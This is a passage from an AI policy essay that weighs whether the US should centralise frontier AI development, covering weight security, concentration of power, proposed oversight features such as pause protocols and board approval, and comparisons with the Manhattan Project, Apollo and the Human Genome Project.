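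Model weights may be easier to protect in one place. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A single project with equally good security would have a 10% chance. But foreign spies could concentrate on it, and a thief would get the combined work of all five. The government could get part of the same benefit by helping private developers reach the higher security levels without merging them.

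The concentration of power is harder to remedy. Today a president who wants to use a frontier model against political opponents needs a company's cooperation, and that company's staff can warn the public or move to a competitor. If there were only one project, the president would control it, and its staff would have no domestic competitor to join. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under a national project, but rate the risks of war, loss of control of AI and a lasting authoritarian regime as high. Under today's light regulation, they rate misuse and loss of control as high and the other two as medium. These are judgements by researchers who favour an international halt, but they identify the main trade-off of a national project, which keeps dangerous models away from criminals by concentrating control of them in the government.

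Forethought, a research group in Oxford, considered the same question in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It leaned against centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power, and thought the effects on security and on the race with China could go either way.

The project's managers would also lose the information that competition provides. Customers can now compare several models, and Amazon's researchers had the skill to find a flaw in Anthropic's models partly because Amazon develops AI itself. Developers also try different safety methods. If a single project chose a poor one, there might be no other domestic developer to show that a better one was possible.

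### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise development, but proposes seven features to make a centralised project less dangerous. The table lists them, with a weakness added for each.

| Feature | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | technical staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can dissent through a protected channel | leaders may ignore them |
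| Pause protocols | staff or leaders can stop work, and each new stage needs a safety case | a close rival makes stopping costly |
| Board oversight | experts with powers from Congress approve key decisions | a president may influence appointments |
| Audit and risk monitoring | one team estimates the risks while another manages them | both rely on the project for information |
| Geopolitics division | specialists track rivals and plan for theft, attack or an internal power grab | intelligence about rivals may be wrong |
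| Verification project | engineers develop ways to check an international agreement, possibly with controls in the chips | rivals may refuse inspection |
| Automated research plan | the board limits what AI may do in research and increases oversight as research speeds up | people may not be able to follow the work |

Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of 2 for its own tests, Anthropic's used 4 and Google DeepMind's used 6. Over a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, those factors would lead to 13, 6 and 5 reports. A smaller factor gives leaders more chances to notice a problem before the next increase, but takes more staff time.

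Reports reduce the risk only if someone can act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a board with legal authority to refuse a new training run, and project leaders who remain willing to abandon rapid development if they find they can't do it safely. The Manhattan Project had no such arrangement. The Allies built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, but by late 1944 they had evidence that Germany had no serious programme. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. An AI project that began because of China might be just as hard to stop if China turned out not to be racing.

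Most of these features would work without centralisation. A law could require private developers to report at each doubling of compute, protect dissenting staff and give an outside board power to stop a training run. The features therefore support careful supervision of any developer more strongly than they support a single project.

### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the genome

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, calculate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak. The Apollo-sized budget mentioned earlier is about 0.8% of GDP, roughly the share all of NASA received at its peak. The Human Genome Project cost far less.

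| Project | Yearly cost as a share of US GDP | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% at its peak | nearly 130,000 at its peak | 3.5 years |
| Apollo | 0.4% at its peak | about 400,000 at its peak | 8 years |
| Human Genome Project | about 0.002% on average | about 2,800 researchers in several countries | 13 years |
| Celera, a private competitor | about 0.001% | a few hundred | about 2 years to a first draft |

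The four cloud companies plan to invest more than 2% of GDP in 2026, over five times the peak share of either of the two largest projects. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought private companies could not afford an effort the size of the Manhattan Project.

They also explain why money helps some projects more than others. A crash programme works when researchers have divided the problem into parts that many teams can solve at the same time. If p is the share of the work that can be divided in this way, k times the resources shorten a project of T years to

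T(1 − p + p/k)

With ten times the resources, a ten-year project takes 8.2 years if resources can speed up 20% of the work (p = 0.2), and 1.9 years if they can speed up 90% (p = 0.9). Physicists were in the second situation by 1942, when they knew roughly how an atomic bomb would work and mainly needed factories to make enriched uranium and plutonium. In 1932 they didn't yet know how a bomb would work, and no budget could have produced one by 1935. The Pentagon's research agency made the mistake of spending about $100 million a year on AI through the Strategic Computing Initiative, from 1983 to 1993, before researchers knew what general AI would require.

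Levin and Maas treated the lack of multibillion-dollar funding for AI laboratories in 2020 as a sign that AI wasn't ready for a crash programme. Laboratories now receive that kind of funding, so by the same test AI is ready, unless investors are wrong. But this weakens the case for a state project, because the companies have already started a crash programme themselves. The government could speed it up mainly by pooling their chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would gain about a year of progress.

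No company owned a reactor or a plutonium plant in 1942, so the Manhattan Project could create an industry without taking anything from a successful business. Companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants under contract. AI companies already own the machines and employ the people who know how to use them, so a state project would begin by disrupting the organisations it depended on, and some of their staff would leave. Frontier models also serve hospitals, banks and schools that would need a supplier during the takeover, whereas the bomb had only one customer.

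Apollo was closer to a purchase contract with a very demanding customer. Contractors and universities employed more than nine-tenths of the people who worked on it, while NASA wrote the specifications, checked the work and decided when to launch. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA stopped crewed flights for about 20 months, redesigned the spacecraft and still reached the Moon before its deadline. This is a good precedent for pausing in the middle of a race, but NASA could impose the delay because its suppliers had no other buyer for a Moon rocket. A frontier developer has millions of other customers and can do without one. Apollo also had a clear finish, whereas a developer that releases one model starts on the next.

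The genome project was the only one of the three with a private competitor at home. The public effort began in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a company that made sequencing machines founded Celera, which planned to sequence the genome in three years for up to $300 million. The public project moved its target up to 2003, and the two sides announced their first drafts together in June 2000.

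Competition with Celera sped up the public Human Genome Project. The project kept its results open by putting new sequences online within a day, and Celera used them in its own assembly. Celera charged companies for access to its data and restricted how they could use it. The economist Heidi Williams later found that these restrictions reduced further research and product development on the affected genes by about 20–30%, compared with genes the public project had sequenced first. This supports having a public AI developer that works alongside private ones and publishes what it safely can.

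The genome was safer to publish than the weights of a frontier model, though, and it didn't go out of date in a few months. The public project also started with most of the trained scientists, and it could respond to Celera by buying the same machines from Celera's sister company. A public AI developer would have to compete with much richer companies for both chips and researchers.
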